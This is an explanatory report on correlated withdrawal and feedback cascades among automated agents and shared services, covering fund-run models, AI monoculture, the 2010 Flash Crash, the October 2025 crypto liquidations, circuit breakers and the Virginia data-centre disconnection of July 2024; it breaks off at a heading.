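# Correlated withdrawal and feedback cascades among AI agents sharing a service

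## What correlated withdrawal is and when it feeds on itself

Correlated withdrawal happens when many users of a service stop using or supplying it within a short time because they respond in the same way to the same conditions. The best-known example is a bank run, in which depositors hear the same news and ask for their money on the same day. Trading programs, protective equipment in data centres, apps that call a server and assistants built on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) can also leave a service without anyone telling them to, some within milliseconds.

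Sometimes a correlated withdrawal only leaves the service with fewer users. In other cases, each departure makes the service worse for the remaining agents, so more of them leave. This is a feedback cascade. Economists have modelled it in banks and funds since the 1980s, and engineers know versions of it from computer networks and power grids. Interest in cascades among AI agents is recent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses the term "destabilising dynamics" for a process in which many agents respond to the same signals with the same action, and their combined action then affects them through their shared environment.

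In this report, a shared service is anything that many agents depend on and that each of them can make better or worse for the rest, such as a market, a bank, a fund, a server or a power grid. An agent is anything that decides whether to stay or leave without asking a person each time. This definition is broader than the one in Reid and colleagues, who deal with language models that repeatedly plan, act with software tools and observe the result. It includes a relay that cuts a building off from the grid when the voltage drops. The relay does no planning, but thousands of relays may have the same setting, which is enough for them to act together.

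Withdrawal takes three forms. An agent can claim back what it put in, as a depositor or fund investor does. It can stop supplying, as a trading program does when it cancels its offers to buy and sell. Or it can switch to another provider or disconnect altogether. Claims drain the service's assets, lost supply leaves the remaining suppliers with more demand to meet, and switching can do most of its damage at the provider that agents switch to.

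### A common cause and a chain of causes

If sixty agents each leave a service on a given day with probability 0.1 and decide independently, about 6 leave, with a standard deviation of 2.3, and the chance that 20 or more leave is below one in a million. If all sixty instead apply the same rule to the same input, they decide identically, so all of them leave on about one day in ten and none leave on the other days. The average is 6 in both cases, and testing the agents one at a time would show no difference between the two groups.

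Real populations lie between these extremes, and Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the middle ground. They wrote it for traders, but it holds generally. If σ² is the variance of one agent's behaviour and ρ the average correlation between pairs of agents, the variance of the average over N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the population grows, but the second doesn't contain N, so adding agents doesn't reduce it. At ρ = 0.5, the number leaving out of 60 has a standard deviation of about 13. With 6,000 agents, independent decisions give an average of 600 departures with a standard deviation of 23. At ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 1,270. A service that plans for 10 per cent turnover because it has many customers is ignoring the second term.

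In this arithmetic, no agent's departure affects another agent. The sixty leave together because they all react to a common signal, meaning information that every agent sees in the same form, such as a price, a status page, a news item or a voltage dip. People often confuse this with a cascade because both look from outside like sixty departures in one minute. In a cascade, however, the fortieth agent would have stayed if the first thirty-nine had stayed, whereas with a common signal it would have left anyway. To tell which occurred, an investigator needs to know whether the service got worse between the early and late departures, and whether the late leavers reacted to that decline or to the original signal, but records often do not show this.

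The remedy depends on whether agents leave because of a common cause or because other agents have left. Giving agents different rules, information or delays helps against a common cause. If departures cause more departures, those measures may only postpone the cascade, and someone has to change how each departure affects the agents that stay.

### Why a sound fund can have a run

A mutual fund shows the feedback in its simplest form. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, use a payoff that builds on a 2010 model of fund runs by Chen and colleagues. The fund has N investors with one share each. An investor who redeems, which means selling the share back to the fund now, receives 1. To raise that cash the fund must sell assets early and at a loss, so each payment of 1 uses up 1 + c of its assets. An investor who waits gets an equal part of whatever is left, multiplied by the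 return r that the remaining assets earn:

r × (N − n(1 + c)) / (N − n)

Here n is the number of other investors who redeem, and r is the fund's fundamentals, meaning its soundness apart from what its investors do.

Suppose there are N = 100 investors, of whom 60 are free to leave and 40 stay whatever happens. Let c = 0.5 and r = 1.5. The fund is a good one because, if no one redeems, it pays every investor 1.5 times what redeeming would.

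| Others who redeem | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from redeeming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.31 | 1 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 59 | 0.42 | 1 |

Waiting pays more below the tipping point of 40 redemptions, and redeeming pays more above it. In general, the tipping point is N(r − 1)/(r(1 + c) − 1). The table also shows strategic complementarity, meaning that leaving becomes more attractive as more others leave.

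An equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by deviating alone, and this fund has two. If an investor expects everyone else to stay, she would get 1.5 by staying and 1 by redeeming, so she stays. If she expects the other 59 who can redeem to do so, she would get 0.42 by staying and 1 by redeeming, so she redeems. The same reasoning applies to everyone who can redeem, so whichever outcome they all expect is the one that happens. In the second case, no one has misread the fund or panicked in the ordinary sense, yet the hundred investors together receive only 75, compared with 150 if all stay, and the forty who could not leave get about 0.38 each.

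*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) introduced the idea that a run can be an equilibrium of a sound institution. The bank in its model serves a real need by letting depositors, who do not know in advance when they will want cash, withdraw at any time while the bank's own money is tied up. The same contract has more than one equilibrium. One of them is a run, which itself causes economic damage rather than only revealing existing problems. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) later described demand deposits as working very well while investors forecast that the bank will survive.

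The second equilibrium exists only if c, the cost of selling early, is high enough. If c is zero, waiting pays r no matter how many redeem. If c is 0.1, an investor who waits while 59 others leave still gets 1.28, so there is no reason to run. With these numbers, a run becomes possible only once c passes about 0.23. Anand and colleagues prove the general result that the fundamentals fall into three ranges. With c at 0.5, everyone should leave if r is below 1, and everyone should stay if r is above about 3.6. Between those values both outcomes are equilibria, so a run is possible even at a fund whose assets will triple in value.

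When all investors see the fundamentals exactly, the theory does not determine which of the two outcomes occurs in the middle range (with slightly blurred private signals, it yields a single threshold). Correlated behavior can then decide the outcome. Suppose 45 of the 60 free investors use the same software, and it redeems in response to a headline. Waiting now pays 0.89, so the other 15 should leave too, even if they know the headline was false. If only 30 had used that software, waiting would still pay 1.18 and the rest could stay. A common signal can therefore trigger a first wave of withdrawals large enough to cross the tipping point, after which the remaining investors do better by leaving too.

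### How far a chain of departures runs

The fund model treats the decision as a single simultaneous choice. Many real withdrawals unfold in steps, and for those the useful number is the branching ratio b, the average number of further departures that one departure causes. If s agents leave at the start, they cause sb more, which cause sb² more, and so on. When b is below 1 the total comes to

s / (1 − b)

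At b = 0.8, ten initial departures lead to an average of 8 more, then 6.4, then about 5, and so on until 50 agents have left, 40 of them because others did. The total would be only 20 at b = 0.5 and 100 at b = 0.9, so raising b from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the total as much as doubling the number of initial departures. If b is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the chain stops only when the agents run out or someone intervenes.

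In practice b changes as the withdrawal proceeds, and how it changes depends on how similar the agents are. The investors in the fund above are identical, so none of them changes their mind until redemptions pass the tipping point, when they all do at once. If some were patient and others short of cash, each would have a different tipping point. If these were spread out so that every ten further departures pushed eight more investors past theirs, b would be 0.8 throughout. Similar agents therefore all stay through small shocks that would make a few members of a mixed population leave, but they all leave together when a shock is large enough. Their stability in small shocks is weak evidence of how they will respond to a large one.

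### When leaving relieves the service

On other services, departures discourage further departures. Each user who leaves a crowded server, for example, makes it faster for those who stay. Economists call this congestion, meaning that an option becomes less attractive as more users choose it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, defines a feedback loop to include both cases. Part of a system's output becomes its input, and the cycle either amplifies a disturbance or damps it.

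Damping makes a runaway chain less likely, but it doesn't protect against simultaneous moves. If two equal servers have 40 and 20 users, ten users should move to balance the load. If each of the 40 moves with probability one quarter, about ten do, give or take three. If all 40 apply the same fixed rule to the same reading of the load, either none move or all of them do, and if all move, the first server is empty and the second has 60 users. At the next reading they may all come back. Reid and colleagues describe the same pattern among shopping agents. A seller cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it, the seller raises its price in response to the surge, and the agents move together to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too.

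Similarity among agents is a problem in both settings, for different reasons. Under complementarity, it can push a population past the tipping point. Under congestion, the good outcome requires agents to do different things, which identical agents cannot do unless they randomise.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name, say, a letter of the alphabet or a city. In one version, players did well by giving the same answer as another player of their own kind, and in another by giving a different one. When the aim was to match, copies of one model did so 72 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for people. When the aim was to differ, the copies still matched 27 per cent of the time, against 3.5 per cent for people. The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy, picking something obscure,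 but they tended to pick the same obscure thing. Pairing different models or raising the randomness of their output reduced these matches, but people were still better at giving different answers, even when randomness was set extremely high. The game has no service to withdraw from, but it tests the ability to choose differently from others, which agents need to avoid congestion.

### Why AI agents might act alike

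AI agents may be especially likely to act alike. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a large number of agents, sold under many names, may run on a handful of models. Copies of one product also share a prompt, the standing instructions that its maker writes. Agents may read the same web pages and data feeds. They also act fast, which leaves people less time to step in. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives a market example of correlated withdrawal, in which agents with similar strategies and a common signal may all try to sell at once. It adds that reliance on a few underlying models could make this much worse.

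Algorithmic monoculture is the general name for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without a shock of that kind. In its model, two firms hire one candidate each, in turn. Each can use its own human ranking of the candidates or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either human ranking. When both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used an independent ranking, its own first choice would often still be available, and under fairly mild conditions that is worth more. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither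 adopted it. The model does not include users leaving a service, but it shows that sensible separate choices of the best available tool can leave a group worse off, so one cannot count on users to diversify on their own.

Raghavan has since partly taken the other side. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics supposed. Critics worry that a shared hiring algorithm locks some people out of work. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs is fixed, so about as many people end up without one whichever algorithms the firms use. That is a good answer for hiring, but it doesn't apply to withdrawal, where the problem is that the number of agents that leave isn't fixed and can be 6 or 60.

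Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give a third. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the same tendency in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions.

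The study by Ross and colleagues is more relevant here because its models had to act. Seven models each made trading decisions in 64 scenarios, and the researchers removed the part of each decision that followed the gap between price and true value. The remaining behaviour was correlated across models, more strongly among more capable ones. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. They estimate that averaging any number of models would still leave about half the variance of a single model's remaining behaviour. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so the link with capability needs a larger sample, though it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found about accuracy. If it holds, the problem will not fade as models improve, and buying from several vendors will help less than one would hope.

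The same researchers also found that correlation can be useful. In their simulated market, agents with accurate information brought the price closer to the true value, and the price became more accurate as their number grew. When every agent instead read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the price error at full participation rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the agents may have been following instructions as much as reasoning badly. That distinction may not matter much for a service that has a common news source.

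Similarity alone also does not determine whether agents stay or leave. In the fund example, sixty copies of a model that all conclude "stay" reach the better equilibrium more reliably than sixty people would. It seems well supported that copies reach the same answer, but exam questions and forecasts cannot show whether agents under stress would choose to leave, or whether their leaving would drive out others. For now, it is a hypothesis that AI agents will withdraw together and set off cascades. Testing it requires evidence from populations of automated agents that could leave a service, and the longest record of those comes from financial markets.

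## Automated traders that stopped trading: May 2010 and October 2025

When automated traders stop trading, they withdraw liquidity, the ability to buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. On an electronic exchange, liquidity consists of standing offers. A trader who will buy 100 contracts at 99 posts that bid in the order book, where it stays until someone sells to her or she cancels it. Suppose the book holds bids for 100 contracts at each whole-number price from 99 down. A sale of 300 contracts then pushes the price down to 97. If traders first cancel half of the bids at each price, the same sale pushes it down to 94.

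An exchange's software matches buyers with sellers, but its users provide the bids. Many bids come from market makers, firms that buy and sell all day, try to hold little at any moment, and earn the small gap between buying and selling prices. When one of them leaves, the gap widens, which gives the others a reason to stay because they earn more per trade. But each sale also moves the price further, and the remaining firms have to buy more of what others sell. On a quiet day, the extra profit usually outweighs this added risk, so a departure encourages the other firms to stay. When nearly everyone wants to sell, the risk can matter more, and each departure then gives the remaining market makers more reason to leave.

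### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the episode in the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. All times below are New York time.

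At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that set its sales at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast the order went through. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had previously taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using people as well as programs that took price into account.

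The 9 per cent rule treats heavy trading as a sign of many buyers. But if intermediaries pass the same contracts among themselves, volume rises without any new buyer, and the program sells more. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands another k times in the next minute. The program then sells 0.09k more contracts for each one sold. At k = 5 this branching ratio is 0.45 and the extra selling soon dies out, but once k passes about 11 the ratio exceeds 1 and the selling grows.

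For the first few minutes there were enough buyers. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and rarely hold a position for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought the falling futures and simultaneously sold the shares in the index, or a fund that tracks it, to profit from the price difference. Their trades moved some of the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

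Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, and the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent. They then traded mostly with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. SEC and CFTC staff compared this to a game of hot potato. The selling program set its pace by trading volume, so it sold faster as volume rose.

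By 2:45:28 the order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the depth at the start of the day. The fund company still had about 40,000 to sell.

At that moment the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. It had detected that the next sales would set off a chain of stop orders (standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level) that would move the price by more than 6 index points, or about half a per cent. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute. The market reopened with an auction at 2:45:33. The price steadied and then rose, although the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

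A second crisis occurred in the stock market. Many firms' trading systems had checks that stopped trading after an unusual price move, partly to limit losses and partly because a sudden fall of several per cent is often a fault in the data feed. At about 2:45 many of these checks tripped together. Staff at each firm then had to assess whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades and how much risk the firm already carried. Some firms resumed trading with wider gaps between their buying and selling prices, some offered to trade smaller amounts, and others stayed out. In some shares the only bids left were placeholders at a cent or so, which market makers had posted to meet a formal duty to quote and never expected to fill. Between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40.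 By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares had nearly returned to their levels before the drop.

Firms with similar thresholds reacted to the same price fall at about the same time. Each pause made sense for the individual firm, but a check on data quality cannot distinguish a broken feed from a real crash, or a crash with an outside cause from one that other firms' pauses have made worse. Firms still deciding whether to pause at 2:46 saw a market that others had just left. That makes a feedback cascade likely in the stock market, though the regulators learned about the pauses largely from interviews, which do not show how many firms would have stayed if the rest had.

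### What the trading records show

The evidence is better for the futures market. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses data on every transaction in the June 2010 E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. The E-mini traded in only one place, so the data cover every account that traded it, more than 15,000 in all. No firm in this market had a duty to keep quoting prices.

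The researchers sorted the accounts by behaviour. To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash, hold end-of-day positions that averaged no more than 5 per cent of its volume, and stay close to its end-of-day position during the day. They called the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. The classification used only the days before the crash, so an account stayed in its class even if it behaved differently on 6 May.

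| | High-frequency traders | Market makers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number active, 3–5 May | 15 | 189 |
| Share of volume, 3–5 May | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of volume, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Largest combined position | about 4,000 contracts | 1,500 contracts |
| Relation between price and position during the fall | no significant change | changed |

Total volume on 6 May was more than double its usual level, so the high-frequency traders dealt in far more contracts than on a normal day despite their smaller share. As a group they kept trading, but they would not hold more contracts than usual. The two classes together always owned fewer than 6,000 contracts, while long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more than long-term buyers bought during the fall. Traders whom Kirilenko and colleagues class as opportunistic bought most of the difference, probably because many of them were arbitrageurs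 who could sell shares at the same time.

The records also show that, on the days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 55 per cent of the sales that used up the last bids at a price just before it dropped by a step. Their normal share of sales to existing bidders was 34 per cent, and just after the price moved it was 15 per cent. The pattern was similar on 6 May. It fits the theory of quote sniping, in which the fastest firms trade against offers that their owners have not had time to update. Traders who expect this have a reason to cancel their bids when prices start to move.

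The paper's judgment of high-frequency traders softened from draft to draft. In 2011 Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these firms did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. By 2014 they wrote that the firms had contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. In the published version they stress that the firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. All three statements can be true. A firm that always gets rid of its contracts within minutes does little harm when there are other buyers but adds to a fall when there are none. A supervisor who had tested these programs on 5 May would have seen the same behaviour they showed on 6 May and had no reason to object.

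The study covers only completed trades, so it cannot show who cancelled bids or when. The market makers' altered behaviour and the near-empty order book both suggest that some market makers pulled back, and SEC and CFTC staff reported that fewer were active at times during the crash. But the data do not show the order in which they left, so they cannot show whether some left because others did. Kirilenko and colleagues also avoid causal claims about positions and prices, since each affects the other.

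### How much blame the sell order deserves

The regulators' account starts with the fund company's order for 75,000 contracts. CME Group, which runs the E-mini market and handled the order, disagreed and maintained that its markets had functioned properly that day. It counted 5.7 million June contracts traded on 6 May, of which the order made up only 1.3 per cent. But the order executed within 20 minutes, so a full day's volume is a poor comparison. Daily volume also overstates how many people wanted to own the contracts, because traders were rapidly passing the same ones among themselves. The order was more than twelve times what all the intermediaries together were prepared to hold.

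Nanex, a data company, argued that the fund company never sent orders that would execute at once, and so could not have pushed the price down by hitting bids. Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained the company's own trades, found that about half of its sell orders were of this type. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen also argue that the usual arbitrage between the future and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down during the crash. If so, the E-mini lost its main outlet for selling pressure just when the fast traders had reached their limits.

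Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara studied the hours before 2:32 and found that trading was unusually one-sided. This is dangerous for market makers because it suggests that their customers know something they do not. On this interpretation, market makers had reason to pull back before the large order arrived. The regulators also describe liquidity as already thinning by then.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that others would believe the price was about to fall. He pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, in 2016. His program ran for more than two hours on the day of the crash, but according to the authorities he switched it off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. His orders may have helped weaken the market by then, but they could not have directly caused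 what came after.

In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". He is probably right that no single cause explains the size of the fall. The large order remains the most plausible trigger, because of its timing and because there was no comparable crash when the same company sold the same amount slowly. But the order alone cannot have been enough, because once others became more willing to buy, the price rose from 2:45:33 even though the program was still selling.

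### Forced sales on 10 October 2025

The crypto crash of October 2025 also began with a price fall that many programs responded to, but a large share of the sellers had no choice. They held perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. A trader puts up a deposit, called collateral, and takes a position several times larger. If the price moves too far against the trader, the exchange's software closes the position by selling it in the market, which is called a liquidation.

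*Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives an example in which a trader deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 worth of a coin. The exchange may close the position once the price falls 9 per cent, which leaves $100 of the deposit. If buyers are still there, the exchange recovers its money. If the best available bid is 15 per cent below the starting price, the loss is $1,500, and someone else has to pay the $500 that the deposit doesn't cover.

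Each forced sale lowers the price and can push the next trader past her limit. Suppose that selling $10 million lowers the price by 0.1 per cent, and that every such fall forces out another $8 million of positions. The branching ratio is then 0.8, and forced sales total $50 million, including the first $10 million. If market makers cancel half of their bids, the same sale lowers the price by 0.2 per cent and forces out $16 million. The ratio rises to 1.6, and the sales grow until few positions bought with borrowed money remain or somebody intervenes. Forced sales by borrowers and voluntary withdrawal by market makers each make the other more harmful.

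The initial shock came from outside the market, when the US government announced steep new tariffs on Chinese imports on 10 October 2025. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) cites FTI Consulting's figure of more than $19 billion in positions liquidated within 24 hours, the largest such total on record. Bitcoin fell to 18 per cent below its all-time high, and many smaller coins lost much more.

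*Where does the criticality live?* (2026) examines the event using a narrower set of data. In its sample, liquidations of bets on rising prices totalled $1.05 billion, up from about $130 million the day before. The value of open contracts fell by 24.6 per cent during the cascade. That is a far larger fall within a day than one would expect if traders had been reconsidering the outlook for tariffs one at a time.

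When a liquidation loses more than the trader's deposit, the exchange first covers the rest from an insurance fund. On 10 and 11 October the losses emptied several of these funds, and a number of exchanges turned at the same time to auto-deleveraging, in which an exchange closes winning traders' positions to cover the loss. In the example above, someone who had bet against the coin would be owed $1,500, but the exchange closes her position at a price that pays $1,000. Huobi, a crypto exchange, appears to have introduced the method in 2015. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) found that Hyperliquid, an exchange whose trades are public, closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way on 10 October, with the closures concentrated in the five minutes after 21:16 UTC.

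Auto-deleveraging closes a losing position without a sale in the order book, so the closure does not push the price down further. But it also affects market makers, many of whom hold opposite positions on two exchanges so that gains on one cover losses on the other. If one exchange closes the winning position, the firm is left with only the losing one. It then has to sell quickly or rebuild its hedge in a market with few bids, and a firm that fears this has reason to leave beforehand. Traders may also leave afterwards out of resentment. *Autodeleveraging* reports that Hyperliquid lost nearly half of its open contracts after the crash, while competitors such as Binance returned to their earlier levels, though these totals do not show why traders left.

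How far market makers caused the collapse is still disputed. Prices show that the order books emptied, but it is harder to establish whether the firms left at the first sign of trouble or because exchanges had closed half of their positions. Hyperliquid's records separate automatic closures from forced sales and ordinary trades, but they do not show what a firm held on other exchanges. No one has yet published a study like the E-mini one that covers every account in the market.

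A second dispute concerns Binance, the largest crypto exchange. It let traders use certain tokens as collateral and valued them at the prices in its own order book. One of these, a token called USDe that is meant to be worth a dollar, fell far below that on Binance while staying close to it elsewhere, and traders who had pledged it faced liquidation. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. According to Binance, which has the most to lose from a different account, the general market reached its low about 15 minutes before the token's steep fall. If so, the token's fall resulted from the crash and caused only further damage.

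Physicists and ecologists have found that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point, so each reading becomes more like the one before. *Where does the criticality live?* looked for this warning sign in the price before the October crash, using 39 combinations of settings, and found a significant rise in the similarity between successive readings in only four. The price became more variable in 34 of the 39, but so did nearly everything else in the data, so variability is a poor warning sign. Across seven crypto cascades, the signals that did appear differed from one event to the next.

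### What trading halts do

The five-second pause of 2010 suggests that briefly halting trading can help stop a fall. The pause gave buyers time to see that the price was low and to post bids, though sellers were free to resume afterwards. One case isn't proof, since the price might have turned anyway, but the timing matched to the second, which makes coincidence hard to believe. Individual shares had no such protection that day, and the market-wide halt required a larger fall than the one that occurred.

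Within weeks the SEC was working with the exchanges on a rule to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. The permanent version, known as limit up-limit down, took effect in stages from April 2013. It forbids trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. For large companies' shares, the band is 5 per cent either way during most of the day. If a share's quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes on every US exchange. The rule prevents a sound company's share from suddenly trading at a cent when its market makers withdraw.

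The first severe test came on 24 August 2015. After heavy losses in China, the S&P 500 fell by about 5 per cent within minutes of the opening, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds over the day. The hardest hit were exchange-traded funds, whose own shares trade on an exchange. Their price normally stays close to the value of what they hold because arbitrageurs buy one and sell the other. That morning, some of the underlying shares were halted or not yet open, so arbitrageurs could not work out what a fund was worth. If the fund itself was halted, they could also be left holding shares they had meant to sell against it. Many withdrew. Some funds that tracked broad indices briefly fell by more than 20 per cent, far more than the shares they held, and were halted repeatedly.

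A halt can cause more traders to withdraw if it stops only part of a connected market. The E-mini pause covered the whole market for that contract and lasted seconds. The 2015 halts affected hundreds of linked securities at different times, and each took away something that traders in other securities needed. The exchanges later changed their reopening rules so that trading in a share restarts with a single auction on its main exchange.

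Halts can also do harm before they happen. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares may count on being able to sell if they fall, which she can't do during a halt. As the price nears the level at which trading will stop, she and everyone else in her position would rather sell now, and their sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect, a case of the strategic complementarity that halts are intended to prevent.

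*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without such a halt. With the halt, prices swing more and trading surges as the price nears the threshold, and large losses become more likely relative to large gains. The central result in the 2017 draft is that having a halt raises the chance that the price reaches the level that triggers it.

On 4 January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market fell far enough to trigger both halts that day, and did so again on 7 January within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and only delayed prices from adjusting.

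*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) measured the effect more closely, using the daily limits that Chinese shares also have individually. By one measure, the pull towards a share's upper limit was six times as strong when the market index was within 3 per cent of a general halt. But the estimate comes from a small group of shares that were rising while the market collapsed, and the urge to buy those may differ from the urge to sell the rest.

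Defenders of halts reasonably reply that selling would speed up near a threshold even if halts had no effect, because a market gets that close only when something has gone badly wrong. Settling the matter would require comparing the same day with and without a halt, which is possible only in models. The Chinese rule was also badly designed. Its second threshold was only 2 percentage points beyond the first, so when trading resumed after the first pause, everyone knew that a small further fall would lock them in until the next day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are 7 and 13 per cent, and reaching either one stops trading for 15 minutes. The market reached the first on four days in March 2020 but did not reach the second on any of them. An industry group that reviewed those halts concluded that they had calmed trading. However, three of the four came within about six minutes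 of the opening, which left little time for a rush before the halt, so March 2020 is weaker evidence against the magnet effect than it looks.

Both sides may therefore be right about different halts. Traders have little reason to get out before a pause of a few seconds, but a strong reason to get out before a halt that could last overnight. Their behaviour also depends on whether they can tell in advance what price will trigger the halt. The 2010 pause depended on stop orders that other traders could not see, so there was no fixed price to get out ahead of. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a related theoretical conclusion, that a halt triggered by how violently the price is moving attracts the price less than a halt at a set level.

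None of these refinements was available to crypto traders in October 2025, because no halt covered all the exchanges. The exchanges operate around the clock in many countries, and no common authority oversees them. Any one of them could have stopped trading, but its customers would have been unable to sell or add to their deposits while prices elsewhere kept falling. Market makers who used it to balance positions on other exchanges would have lost that protection, much as the arbitrageurs did in August 2015. An exchange that halts alone also risks losing customers to those that stay open.

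## Data centres and generators that disconnected from the power grid together

Data centres and power stations have protective controllers that can disconnect them from the grid within a fraction of a second. Most of these controllers compare a measurement with a fixed limit and open a switch when the measurement crosses it. They are not AI agents, but they are useful for comparison because grid operators measure large disconnections closely and engineers know many of the decision rules. With a trading program or a language model, investigators usually have to infer the rules from its behaviour.

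The controllers respond mainly to frequency and voltage. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. It is nearly the same across a connected grid, and it rises when power stations produce more than customers use. Voltage varies from place to place. Engineers often express it as a fraction of its normal value, so 0.9 "per unit" is 10 per cent below normal.

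### Three dips in a minute: Virginia, 10 July 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia took about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand off the grid without warning. In January 2025, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, published its findings in an *Incident Review*.

At about 7 p.m. a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges to earth, failed and short-circuited a 230-kilovolt (kV) line. Protective switches disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds. Many short circuits on overhead lines clear by themselves, so the switches then reconnected the line automatically, first from both ends together and then from each end in turn. The arrester was still broken, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. There were six short circuits in 82 seconds, and each lowered the voltage nearby to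 between 25% and 40% of its nominal level for less than 70 milliseconds.

Data centres protect themselves against voltage dips with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which runs the computers from batteries or a flywheel until the grid recovers or a diesel generator starts. Battery systems usually return to the grid automatically once the voltage is normal. Flywheel systems start a diesel engine straight away, and staff typically have to switch the load back by hand.

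Many sites also had a controller that counted disturbances. Typically, after three dips within one minute, it switched the site to backup power and kept it there until a person reconnected it. Bauer (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours.

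The rule is reasonable for a single site, because three dips in a minute suggest a grid in trouble and each dip draws on batteries that the site may soon need. But these dips all came from one broken part and an automatic retry schedule. If the second pair of retries had waited just over a minute, with the later gap unchanged, no 60-second period would have contained three dips. NERC now advises grid operators to consider the possible loss of data-centre load when they set these schedules.

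The sudden drop in demand raised the frequency to 60.047 Hz, and it took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 1.07 per unit because less power was flowing through the lines. Operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC judged that neither rise put the grid at risk, and data centre staff later reconnected their load by hand without serious trouble.

This was correlated withdrawal without a runaway cascade. The broken line would have produced the same six voltage dips at the same times even if every data centre had stayed connected. Departures also raised the voltage, and the controllers counted voltage drops, so one site's departure did not add to another site's count.

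### A second wave in July 2026

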